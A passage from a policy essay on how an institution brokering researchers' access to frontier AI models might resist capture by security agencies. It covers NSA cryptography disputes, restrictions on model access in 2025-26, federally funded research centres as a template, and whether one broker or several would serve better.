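A broker's designers could meet most of these objections by limiting political control to its total budget and broad priorities. Legislators would set both, and could change them for new projects with a year's notice. They and the government would have no say over which researchers the broker admits, what those researchers publish, or whether an approved study may finish. A new government could then shrink the broker or change its priorities, but could not withhold funding to stop a particular study it disliked.

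## Influence by security agencies

Keeping politicians out of decisions about individual studies does not address the few studies that are dangerous. Intelligence and defence agencies have the best claim to stop those. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in a wide range of software, only to selected organisations because it thought a general release was too dangerous. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

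A broker would be a tempting target for spies because it would hold the means of reaching several developers' models. Some studies would also need models with their safeguards off. Developers already supply such versions to CAISI, the US testing centre, according to its May 2026 announcement of new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spy might therefore gain more by breaking into a careless broker than into a single developer.

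But these agencies have interests of their own. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. If a researcher found a flaw in a widely used AI system, the NSA's defenders would want the developer to fix it, while its spies might prefer to keep it secret. A broker that receives a request to stop the study can't easily tell which motive is behind it.

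### Seven ways to restrict a study

| Channel | What it protects | What research it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (making information secret by law) | Attack methods and test questions that would help an enemy | Publication, and replication by anyone outside the secret |
| Clearances | Restricted material, from spies and careless insiders | Work by people who fail the check or can't wait for it |
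| Nationality rules | Technology, from rival states | Any project with the wrong passport on the team |
| Seconded staff (officials on loan to the broker) | The broker's ability to recognise a danger | Proposals that a quiet word discourages before anyone records a refusal |
| Contracts | Secure facilities and research the agency needs | Topics the agency won't pay for |
| Prepublication review | The public, from instructions for misuse | Findings about flaws that the agency exploits or would find embarrassing |
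| Veto over recipients | Powerful tools, from untrustworthy users | Any work by a group the agency distrusts, whatever the topic |

Nationality rules have the widest reach because they apply whatever the study is about. Suppose each member of a university team has a 50% chance of being a foreign national, which is roughly the share among doctoral students in American computer science. A team of four would then have a one in 16 chance (0.5^4) of containing only citizens. Some teams could drop a member, but a broker with researchers in several countries would have to exclude most of them to apply the rule.

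Influence through seconded staff and contracts leaves the least evidence. An official on loan may advise an applicant that a topic is "difficult", and an agency that funds only one kind of study never has to refuse the others. Cultural capture, in which a broker slowly adopts another group's assumptions, can therefore benefit a security agency as it does a company.

### Prepublication review in cryptography

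Cryptography was largely a government monopoly until the 1970s, when university mathematicians began to publish important work. The NSA worried that these papers would help other countries strengthen their own codes or attack American ones. In 1978 the Patent Office used an invention secrecy law to order George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee to keep a cipher device secret. The government withdrew the order after protests.

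The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an arrangement that academics would accept. At his request the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group, which in 1981 recommended voluntary review. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes, explaining why as far as secrecy allowed. A five-member committee, with only a minority appointed by the NSA, could advise on disputes. Authors would remain free to publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that the public needed good cryptography for its own privacy and that restraints would damage the field.

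Davida's fears mostly did not come true. The NSA seems to have asked for few changes, and public cryptography grew rapidly through the 1980s. The agency even appears to have defended openness once. In early 1987 the US Army had a secrecy order placed on work by three Israeli researchers, and the government lifted it within days, reportedly with the NSA's help.

But for some authors the review was not voluntary in practice. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which had large government contracts, agreed. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. No harm became public, but damage to intelligence work seldom does. The case shows that an agency can influence publication without legal power over a paper if it has some other hold on the author's employer. A broker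 that relied on a security agency for money, or for the licence of its secure facility, would be in Xerox's position whenever the agency made a request.

### The NSA and a weak standard

NIST also writes the standards that software makers follow when choosing cryptography. In 2006 it approved a method of generating random numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. Encryption depends on random numbers, and anyone who can predict them can work out the keys.

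The method generates random numbers using two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and the NSA had supplied both points. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them. With that number and about 32 bytes of output, an attacker could predict everything the generator produced afterwards. Shumow and Ferguson didn't claim that the NSA had kept such a number, and NIST left the method in its standard.

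In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to influence commercial encryption standards. The New York Times concluded that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. NIST advised against using the method and then withdrew it.

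In 2014, a panel of outside experts reviewed NIST's conduct. The panel wanted NIST to keep consulting the NSA, which has more cryptographers than any university, but recommended that NIST hire enough specialists of its own to assess the agency's advice and reject it when necessary. It also recommended that NIST keep a public record of how it reaches its decisions.

The NSA has never publicly admitted to a back door. In 2015 its research director, Michael Wertheimer, called its continued support for the method after 2007 regrettable, but he described the trapdoor only as a possibility. An older case also counts in the agency's favour. Critics long suspected that the NSA had sabotaged the Data Encryption Standard of the 1970s by influencing part of its internal design, but around 1990 academics found that this part resisted a powerful attack they had just discovered unusually well. IBM's designers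 had known of the attack and kept quiet at the NSA's request. However, the agency had also favoured a short key, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine cracked the encryption in under three days.

So the same agency's secret advice strengthened one standard and probably weakened another, and NIST could not tell good advice from bad by trusting the agency. A broker has the same problem when an official says a study is too dangerous but cannot say why. The broker needs at least one or two people with security clearances on its own payroll to look at the evidence.

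### The Navy and the ocean

The cryptographers' disputes concerned existing papers, but security agencies may also influence which research gets done. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that US Navy money shaped which questions American oceanographers asked during the Cold War. The Navy needed to hide its submarines and find Soviet ones, so it paid generously for research on how sound travels through water, on deep currents and on the shape of the sea floor. Much of the resulting science was excellent, but Oreskes argues that the Navy's funding also left gaps in knowledge, particularly about life in the ocean.

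Secrecy also slowed work that the Navy had paid for. The Navy classified detailed depth measurements, and Harry Hess, a geologist and naval reserve officer who helped develop the theory that the sea floor spreads, spent years trying to get them released. Clearance decisions also kept Harald Sverdrup, the Norwegian director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, from seeing some of the institution's most important research. He lost access to secret Navy work during the Second World War after colleagues questioned his loyalty.

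Her account has several weak points. The Navy was not uniformly restrictive. In a 1950s survey of the Pacific floor, it kept the depths secret but allowed publication of the magnetic measurements, which became important evidence for plate tectonics. Many oceanographers also insisted that they had followed their own curiosity. The naval historian Gary Weir's *An Ocean in Common* (2001) portrays scientists and officers negotiating a shared programme, often led by the scientists.

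The historian Daniel Kevles raised a deeper objection in 1990, replying to Paul Forman, who had made a similar argument about physics. Kevles doubted that physics had a true course from which military money could divert it, because a science is whatever its practitioners do. By the same reasoning, Oreskes needs to say what oceanographers would have studied without the Navy. There might have been much less oceanography of every kind, including biology.

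Kevles's objection makes it hard to show that a whole field was distorted, but it applies much less to a broker, whose decisions can be compared with its charter and the proposals it receives. If referees rate studies of chatbots' effects on children as highly as studies of cyberattacks, but an agency's contracts pay only for the cyberattack studies, the mismatch is easy to see. Oreskes's evidence suggests that a broker shouldn't rely on researchers to report this kind of influence, because they rarely feel pressured when they are paid to study questions that interest them.

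### New names for the AI institutes

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

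Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's promise at its founding in 2023 that it would explore "all the risks", including bias and misinformation. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the change could leave many harms to people and society unaddressed.

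Kyle (2025) gave fuller reasons in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee ten days later. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over 18 months, and that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He also left open the possibility that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. These are respectable reasons, and an elected minister gave them openly. Nobody has shown that a security agency asked for the change, so it isn't capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. But a broker hosted by AISI would have inherited the narrower remit immediately, and a team studying bias would have had to go elsewhere for access.

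On 3 June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He said CAISI would be industry's main contact in government and would assess "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also evaluate adversaries' AI systems, work with the intelligence agencies and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation.

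Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed a continuation of the core mission under another name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Testing continued, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. But Lutnick's instructions brought the centre closer to industry at least as much as to the security agencies, so in 2025 it could have moved further towards either.

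By June 2026, security officials were winning the contest over CAISI's role. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and carried by Hindustan Times, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect. They also had it take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman did not address the halt directly, but said the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. CAISI continued to test models internally. OpenAI had lobbied to preserve the centre's role, which suggests a developer may sometimes prefer a civilian body to a secret one.

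### Who got the restricted models

Before any executive order, the White House influenced who could use Mythos. Anthropic had given it to about 50 organisations that manage critical infrastructure and wanted to add roughly 70 more, but administration officials objected on security grounds. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reports that, according to one unnamed source, some officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work. An official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg, but not this second reason. If it is true, the government was partly protecting its own access to computing power, a concern unrelated to whether the other 70 organisations could be trusted.

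Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. As the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out, it works in three steps:

- Officials design a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered".
- Developers may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
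- The government and the developer together choose those partners, with the aim of encouraging secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

The order cites national security and faster innovation, and says it does not create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

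On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, as South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported. By 1 July it had cleared both models after a cyber review, according to Ticong's *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (2026).

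OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On the same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in practice created involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, reached much the same conclusion.

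The government finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. On 27 August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models and did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it barred developers from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

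The Mythos episode was short, and the government may have had a good reason that it couldn't disclose. Vetting the first users of a model that can break into computers is a sensible precaution. But the trusted partners' published purpose is to defend infrastructure, which fits a hospital network or a bank but not a university team studying whether the model deceives its users. Unless a broker persuaded the government to accept research as a reason for access, its projects would start only after the restrictions ended.

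### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". His announcement, reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), also named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office. The force answers to the president and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

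Trump's stated aims were to keep America in the lead and to protect the interests of all Americans. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), Clayton had called AI a "national security issue" in September and rejected calls for a pause because other countries would carry on.

The appointment alone is weak evidence of influence by security agencies. Clayton spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer, chaired the SEC, and had led the intelligence agencies for only two months when he was appointed. The force coordinates policy and has no announced power to approve research. The list of groups it will deal with is more telling. It consists of consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but not universities. The force's named leadership also leaves out the government's science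 agencies. A broker would probably have to present itself as a public interest group to be heard.

### Safeguards

A separate classified track would let a broker support dangerous work without requiring clearances for everyone else. American policy has had a version of this since 1985, when President Reagan's directive on fundamental research made classification the proper way to restrict it and left unclassified work open as far as possible. The classified track could grow to include every interesting question, so the broker should assign each project to a track before the work starts. Then nobody could classify an awkward result by moving the study afterwards. A genuinely dangerous discovery in an open project would need an exception, with a quick outside check. The classified track should have a separate budget, so that an agency that cancelled it couldn't also cut funding for the open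 track.

Written refusals would have helped Anthropic, whose letter gave no specifics. An agency could keep the details secret but would have to cite a ground from a public list, such as help with cyberattacks or doubt about a named person. Each refusal should expire unless the agency renews it. Ninety days would be too long, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than 90 days after it began restricting GPT-5.6. A 30-day limit, renewable once with a senior official's signature, would better match the order's own 30-day window. If a real danger lasts longer, the outside reviewers should have to approve any further renewal.

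Publishing a count of restrictions takes little effort and reveals almost nothing sensitive. The Patent Office already counts its secrecy orders, of which roughly 6,000 have been in force in recent years. But a total can mislead. If agencies stopped four of a broker's 200 proposals, the rate would be only 2%, but if all four concerned a model that only eight teams had asked to study, agencies would have stopped half of the proposed work on it. The broker should therefore break the figures down by type of model and ground for refusal, and include both formal restrictions and those that agencies requested informally. Even then, the count would omit studies that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

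An outside appeal is the strongest of these protections because someone other than the agency examines the reason. The cryptographers' committee of 1981 could only advise. A better model is the panel that hears appeals over the secrecy of US government documents, whose members come from several departments. It has released additional material in most of the cases it has decided, which suggests that agencies keep too much secret when they decide alone. A broker's panel would need cleared scientists as well as officials, and a deadline of perhaps two weeks. The executive order provides no outside appeal and expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

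The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a check at an earlier stage. It objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It recommends that defence-sponsored research centres assess the tests and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Public criteria would help a broker more than outside assessors, because applicants could see what they had to prove. The research centres would also not be very independent of the NSA, because they depend on Pentagon contracts and the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

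None of this binds an agency that bypasses the broker. The June order went to Anthropic, so if a broker's researchers had lost access that evening, the broker would have had no refusal to count or appeal. The broker's statute would need to give it the right to challenge any government order that ends an approved study, including one addressed only to the developer.

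## Federally funded research centres as a template

The United States government has shared secrets with private organisations for decades through federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs). A university, non-profit or company runs each centre under contract for a government agency, its sponsor. Los Alamos, which designed the atomic bomb, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds Mars rovers, are both FFRDCs. Several proposals for AI research borrow this structure because an access broker would also have to keep other people's secrets.

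According to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for Congress (Gallo, 2026), 12 agencies sponsor 41 centres. Of these, 26 are laboratories that develop new technology, ten are study centres that advise agencies on policy and strategy, and five help agencies to specify, choose and test complex systems. In fiscal 2024 the centres spent over $31 billion of federal research money, about 17% of the total. The smallest, which studies nuclear waste, spent $4.4 million, and the largest, Sandia National Laboratories, spent $4.6 billion. A broker that spent $30 million a year would be the fourth smallest.

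### What the regulation requires

*Part 35* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, lets an agency set up a centre only for a special long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. The agency and the centre then sign a sponsoring agreement on these terms:

- **Length:** The agreement lasts up to five years. The sponsor can renew it, after a review, for up to five years at a time.
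- **Access:** The centre gets more access than an ordinary contractor to the data of the government and its suppliers, including sensitive and proprietary data.
- **Conduct:** The centre must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, avoid organisational conflicts of interest, and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor.
- **Competition:** The centre may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms, or bid against them for federal work other than running an FFRDC. The rest of its parent organisation may bid.
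- **Other customers:** The agreement specifies whether the centre may work for anyone except the sponsor, and for whom.
- **Closure:** The agreement provides for an orderly end, including who owns the assets.

In the review, the sponsor considers whether it still needs the centre, whether someone else could do the work, and how well the centre has met its needs while staying objective. The head of the agency then decides whether to keep sponsoring it. If the agency no longer needs the centre, another agency can take it over. If none does, the centre must close.

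Agencies have also adopted a plainer rewrite, *FAR Overhaul*, while officials revise the whole regulation. The formal rulemaking began in June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. The rewrite changes little for research centres, but it no longer gives for-profit organisations as an example of possible outside customers. The omission doesn't ban such customers, but a broker that wanted to take money from developers would need its agreement to allow it expressly.

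### The case for copying it

The argument for making a broker a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is that developers won't open their models to an institution that might leak secrets or compete with them. An FFRDC already handles classified and proprietary material, and it has no products to sell. It is also exempt from many federal limits on pay and hiring, so it can recruit people who understand the internals of models. Its agreements are usually renewed, so it has decades to build expertise and earn developers' trust.

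The centres have long experience with secrets, but they get special access only to data held by the government and its suppliers. An AI company that sells nothing to the government has no obligation to give an FFRDC access, so a broker with this status would still depend on such companies' cooperation. The centres' security record also includes serious failures. Gallo recounts that Los Alamos lost track of two computer hard drives in 2000. In 2004 it closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser accident partly blinded a student. A broker would be much smaller and handle nothing as dangerous as nuclear weapons, but a similar closure would interrupt every project it supported.

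The evidence on commercial conflicts is better. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2019 that all five of the Defense Department's study centres had conflict-of-interest policies and practices in line with the rules. A trade association of contractors argues that many private engineering firms are now as free of conflicts, though its members would gain from the work. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, an advisory committee of business leaders, thought that companies could provide most of the technical services that had once required an FFRDC. It still saw good reasons to use one, including access to competitors' confidential information, which a broker dealing with several rival developers would also need.

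A centre that is free of commercial interests can still depend on its sponsor. *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026), from the National Science Foundation's statistics office, NCSES, reports that the federal government paid for about 98% of the centres' research every year from 2015 to 2020. Businesses paid for less than 1% in 2020. A typical centre therefore has far more to fear from its sponsor than from a company that dislikes its findings.

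A broker that is allowed to pay specialists well also needs the money to do so. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the cap on most government salaries, which is a little under $200,000, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. Paying 20 specialists would take about $8 million a year at twice the cap and $20 million, or two-thirds of a $30 million budget, at five times. The federation argues more convincingly that some researchers will accept less money for the freedom to choose important problems and publish the results.

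Congress also limits the Defense Department's centres. Since 1993 the department's yearly spending bills have barred it from creating new ones, and they cap the staff time that existing centres can spend on its work. Defence officials told the GAO that demand far exceeded the cap and that some work had to wait for later years, according to a 2018 report. These limits don't apply to civilian agencies, which is one reason to give a broker a civilian sponsor.

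### How stable the centres are

Some of the centres have lasted for decades. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, has run one for the Air Force since 1946, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. Weak competition partly explains this stability. Federal law lets agencies choose the operators of their centres without open bidding. In 2008 the GAO found that most agencies required competition anyway but the Defense Department did not. A year later, NASA's inspector general found that the agency had renewed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's contract without assessing possible competitors as required.

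Competition has drawbacks too. The Energy Department estimated in 2009 that a contest took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3–5 million. It also concluded that most new contractors had performed no better overall than the ones they replaced. A broker's operator would probably hold access agreements with developers, and a new operator might have to renegotiate them. Holding a contest only after a bad review would be sensible, as long as the sponsor doesn't conduct that review alone.

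Even a long-established centre can lose the support of the government that funds it. In December 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced that the National Science Foundation would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, an FFRDC that had served university scientists since 1960. He accused it of climate alarmism. MITRE also ran the CVE programme through an FFRDC, and its contract for that work nearly lapsed in 2025.

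The centres' supervisors have drawn criticism for both too little oversight and too much. In 2022 the GAO found that the defence office in charge of the department's centres did not receive yearly information on how well they performed. In 2024 it found that the Department of Homeland Security was not properly analysing its own officials' feedback on its centres. In 2013, critics including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress complained that hundreds of Energy Department staff were second-guessing routine decisions by laboratory managers.

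Critics also worry about mission creep, in which a centre gradually takes on work that has little to do with its original purpose. Efforts to limit it could backfire for a broker. If the broker's charter described outside researchers as extra customers, the sponsor would cut their projects first.

Whether a centre can publish its research depends on its contract. *Part 35* encourages agencies to share research results with the private sector, subject to their rules on security and data protection, but it does not give a centre the right to publish. Defence contracts often require an official's approval before a contractor releases even unclassified information, unless the work counts as fundamental research. RAND still publishes a great deal, but the approval requirement is a form of prepublication review, and an outside academic should not have to accept it to use a broker.

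### NIST's cybersecurity centre

The closest existing centre to a civilian AI broker is the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which MITRE runs for NIST. It took about 17 months to set up, from the first public notice in April 2013 to the award of the contract in September 2014. In fiscal 2024 it spent $23.6 million of federal research money.

NIST sets the centre's work programme. It chooses a security problem, often after consulting companies, and publishes a draft project description for comment. It then issues a public notice inviting technology companies to contribute products and staff. Those that join sign a research agreement with NIST and build a working example with the centre's engineers in its laboratory. After another round of comments, NIST publishes the result as a free guide.

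This process is open by the standards of government research, since an outsider can suggest a topic, criticise a draft or offer a product. But NIST doesn't promise to use every product, and a university researcher with a different question has no right to use the laboratory, to get a decision on a proposal or to appeal. *Part 35* has no category for such a researcher. It defines sponsors and "nonsponsors", but a nonsponsor is an organisation that pays the centre for specific work.

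NCSES's *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) shows that MITRE runs six centres, for sponsors that include the Defense Department and the tax authorities. On Gallo's figures, these centres spent about $2.4 billion of federal research money in 2024, of which the defence centre accounted for 60% and NIST's for 1%. If a study at a MITRE-run broker upset the Pentagon, MITRE's managers would have to worry about a contract much larger than the broker's. The regulation requires only that the centre be a separate unit, so a broker would be safer with an operator that has no other large government contracts.

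### Proposals for AI

In 2021 a Stanford group led by the law professor Daniel Ho proposed a national research cloud to give academics computing power and government data. The group favoured starting with federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) at the agencies that held the data, which would make sharing easier, and saw a public-private partnership as a longer-term option. Starting with FFRDCs made sense because the government already owned the data researchers wanted, but the models a broker would give access to belong to their developers.

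The National AI Research Resource pursues a similar goal. The National Science Foundation has invited bids to run a permanent operations centre for it, as GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* reported, with a deadline in February 2026. Like the pilot, the new centre would serve outside researchers. The more recent proposals for secure AI centres mostly serve the government:

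| Proposal | Form | Yearly cost | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory, small version | New FFRDC for the Commerce Department | A few tens of millions of dollars | Commerce |
| National AI Laboratory, full version | The same | Perhaps $130 million, the budget of a comparable centre | Commerce |
| Testing of "covered" models | Existing defence FFRDCs | $20–50 million, after $30–75 million in the first year | The NSA and other security agencies |
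| CAISI+ | A larger government office | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | The president, security officials and researchers on its staff |

The National AI Laboratory would study how models behave, develop standards and advise on export controls. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the sponsor should set the objectives and let the centre decide how to meet them. This would give the laboratory's own scientists considerable freedom. Academics elsewhere would benefit from its publications, but the plan includes no way for them to propose studies. The federation also expects a new FFRDC to take about 18 months to set up, which is a long time in AI.

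The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) gives a more detailed version of the plan to have defence centres check models against the government's classified threshold. The memo stresses that the centres don't depend on developers for funding. But the NSA sponsors one of the four centres it names, the Center for Communications and Computing, so that centre would be checking the work of the agency that decides whether to renew its agreement.

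The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes CAISI+, which would enlarge the existing government centre instead of using a new contractor. CAISI+ would keep the federal pay limits that the National AI Laboratory is meant to escape, and it would be even closer to the government of the day. Another approach is to fund research without a new centre. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a joint programme between the Pentagon research agency and the National Science Foundation, working with CAISI, on AI problems that matter for national security but have little commercial appeal. That approach suits a defined set of topics, but a broker needs permanent staff to manage access agreements and secure facilities.

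### What a broker's charter would have to change

Some FFRDCs already serve outsiders. Astronomers from around the world apply for time on the telescopes of the National Radio Astronomy Observatory, and expert panels rank their proposals. Scientists use the Energy Department's X-ray sources in much the same way, free if they plan to publish and at full cost if they want to keep the results private. So a centre can allocate a scarce resource to people who don't work for its sponsor under the existing regulation. Unlike the observatory, which operates its own telescopes, a broker would still need each developer's consent or a law that compels access.

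The choice of sponsor would do the most to make this possible. A centre's work has to be integral to its sponsor's mission, and the National Science Foundation's mission is to support other people's research. At the Commerce Department or the Pentagon, outside projects would always seem secondary. The foundation already sponsors five centres, four of which are observatories or laboratories that university scientists use. But Vought said the foundation would break up the atmospheric centre, so the choice of sponsor won't protect a broker from the White House.

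The charter should limit how much of the centre's staff time the sponsor can take. Suppose the broker has 40 engineers, and each of its 100 projects needs 0.4 of an engineer's year. If the sponsor borrowed 12 engineers for six months to test an alarming new model, it would use six staff-years, enough for 15 outside projects. Capping the sponsor's requests at 10% of staff time would limit the loss to four staff-years, or ten projects.

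The duty of full disclosure should let a sponsor see the accounts, the staff's conflicts of interest, the list of projects and the reasons for refusals, but not researchers' unpublished results or developers' confidential information about their models. Otherwise, researchers would be less willing to apply, and developers would be less willing to share information that might reach regulators or military agencies. The agreement could define the centre's "affairs" to exclude both, but a determined sponsor might successfully challenge that definition, so it would be better to put the exclusion in a statute.

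The charter would also have to create a status for approved researchers who don't pay for the work, which the regulation lacks. The Energy Department's standard clause, in FindLaw's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2025), lets a laboratory accept work from nonsponsors within set limits, but it is written for paying customers. An approved researcher should have an enforceable right to finish and publish the study, subject only to narrow deletions. Private evaluators might complain that a subsidised centre was taking their business. The broker could largely avoid this by arranging access for researchers and leaving paid testing to others.

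The review should cover more than the sponsor's needs. The Defense Business Board recommended that independent experts assess each defence centre every seven to ten years. Independent experts assessing a broker should also survey researchers, including those it refused access, and publish their findings before the agency's head decides on renewal.

Over 20 years, a centre on five-year agreements would come up for renewal four times, so four of the five presidential terms would include a decision on its future. The agency could make each decision two years before the agreement expires, so that projects already under way would have time to finish if it refused to renew. The regulation already requires a plan for the orderly end of the agreement and for the use of any reserves, so the charter could dedicate them to completing approved studies.

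## One broker or several

A broker set up as a federal research centre would probably be the only one in its country, so a researcher it refused would have no other broker to apply to. If there were several, a refused researcher could apply to another, but a spy who had been refused could do the same.

A single gatekeeper takes every application and makes every decision. A country that wanted more than one broker could arrange them in three ways:

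- **Competing brokers** accept the same kinds of proposals, and a researcher can apply to all of them.
- **Brokers divided by field** each cover a subject, such as cybersecurity or the effects of chatbots on their users, so each applicant has one place to apply.
- **Brokers under common rules** choose projects separately but follow the same standards on security and conflicts of interest, which an outside body enforces.

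### Reasons to have one

Each broker would have access to several developers' models. If each had a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, three brokers would have about a 3% chance a year of at least one. Developers would also have to vet three sets of staff and facilities, giving them three times as many opportunities to object.

Several brokers would also spread scarce expertise thinly. A single broker that could afford 20 specialists in model internals might have several for each kind of study. If three brokers split those specialists, each would have six or seven.

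Having several brokers is expensive because each has to pay its own fixed costs. Suppose a $30 million broker spends $6 million on fixed costs, such as a secure facility and lawyers, and $240,000 on each project. It can support 100 projects. Three brokers sharing the same $30 million would spend $18 million on fixed costs and could support only 50. The fixed costs are invented, but a secure facility that serves fewer people is unlikely to cost much less.

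A single broker also has more bargaining power. A developer has to accept its terms or publicly refuse to deal with it. If there were three, the developer could sign with whichever gave it the most time to review papers and still claim to support outside research.

### Reasons to have several

Any broker will sometimes turn down good proposals, especially strange ones, and another broker may see their value. Brokers will also disagree about what is worth studying. One run by computer security specialists might not see the point of a project on how chatbots talk to bereaved people.

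Having several brokers also makes capture harder, because anyone who wants to stop a study has to influence all of them. But this protects researchers much better against a donor or a hostile director than against a developer. All the brokers would need access to the same developer's model, so the developer could threaten not to renew any broker's access. A security agency that restricts the model itself would also stop every broker's projects.

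### How the errors add up

Suppose that a broker wrongly refuses 15% of sound but unusual projects, and wrongly admits 2% of dangerous applicants, such as people who plan to steal the model. If three brokers with these error rates judge independently, a sound project fails only if all three refuse it:

0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.3%

A dangerous applicant who tries all three gets in unless all three say no:

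1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98) = 5.9%

Whether this is a good trade depends on how many sound projects and dangerous applicants there are. Suppose 40 sound unusual projects and two dangerous applicants apply each year. Over ten years, one broker would wrongly refuse 60 of the projects and admit an average of 0.4 dangerous applicants. Three brokers would refuse one or two of the projects and admit an average of about 1.2 dangerous applicants. That is about 59 more projects approved and 0.8 more dangerous applicants admitted. One broker would be better only if admitting a dangerous applicant did more harm than about 75 unusual projects did good. That seems very unlikely for ordinary queries to a model that anyone can buy, but it could well be true for a model that can break into computers and has its safeguards off.

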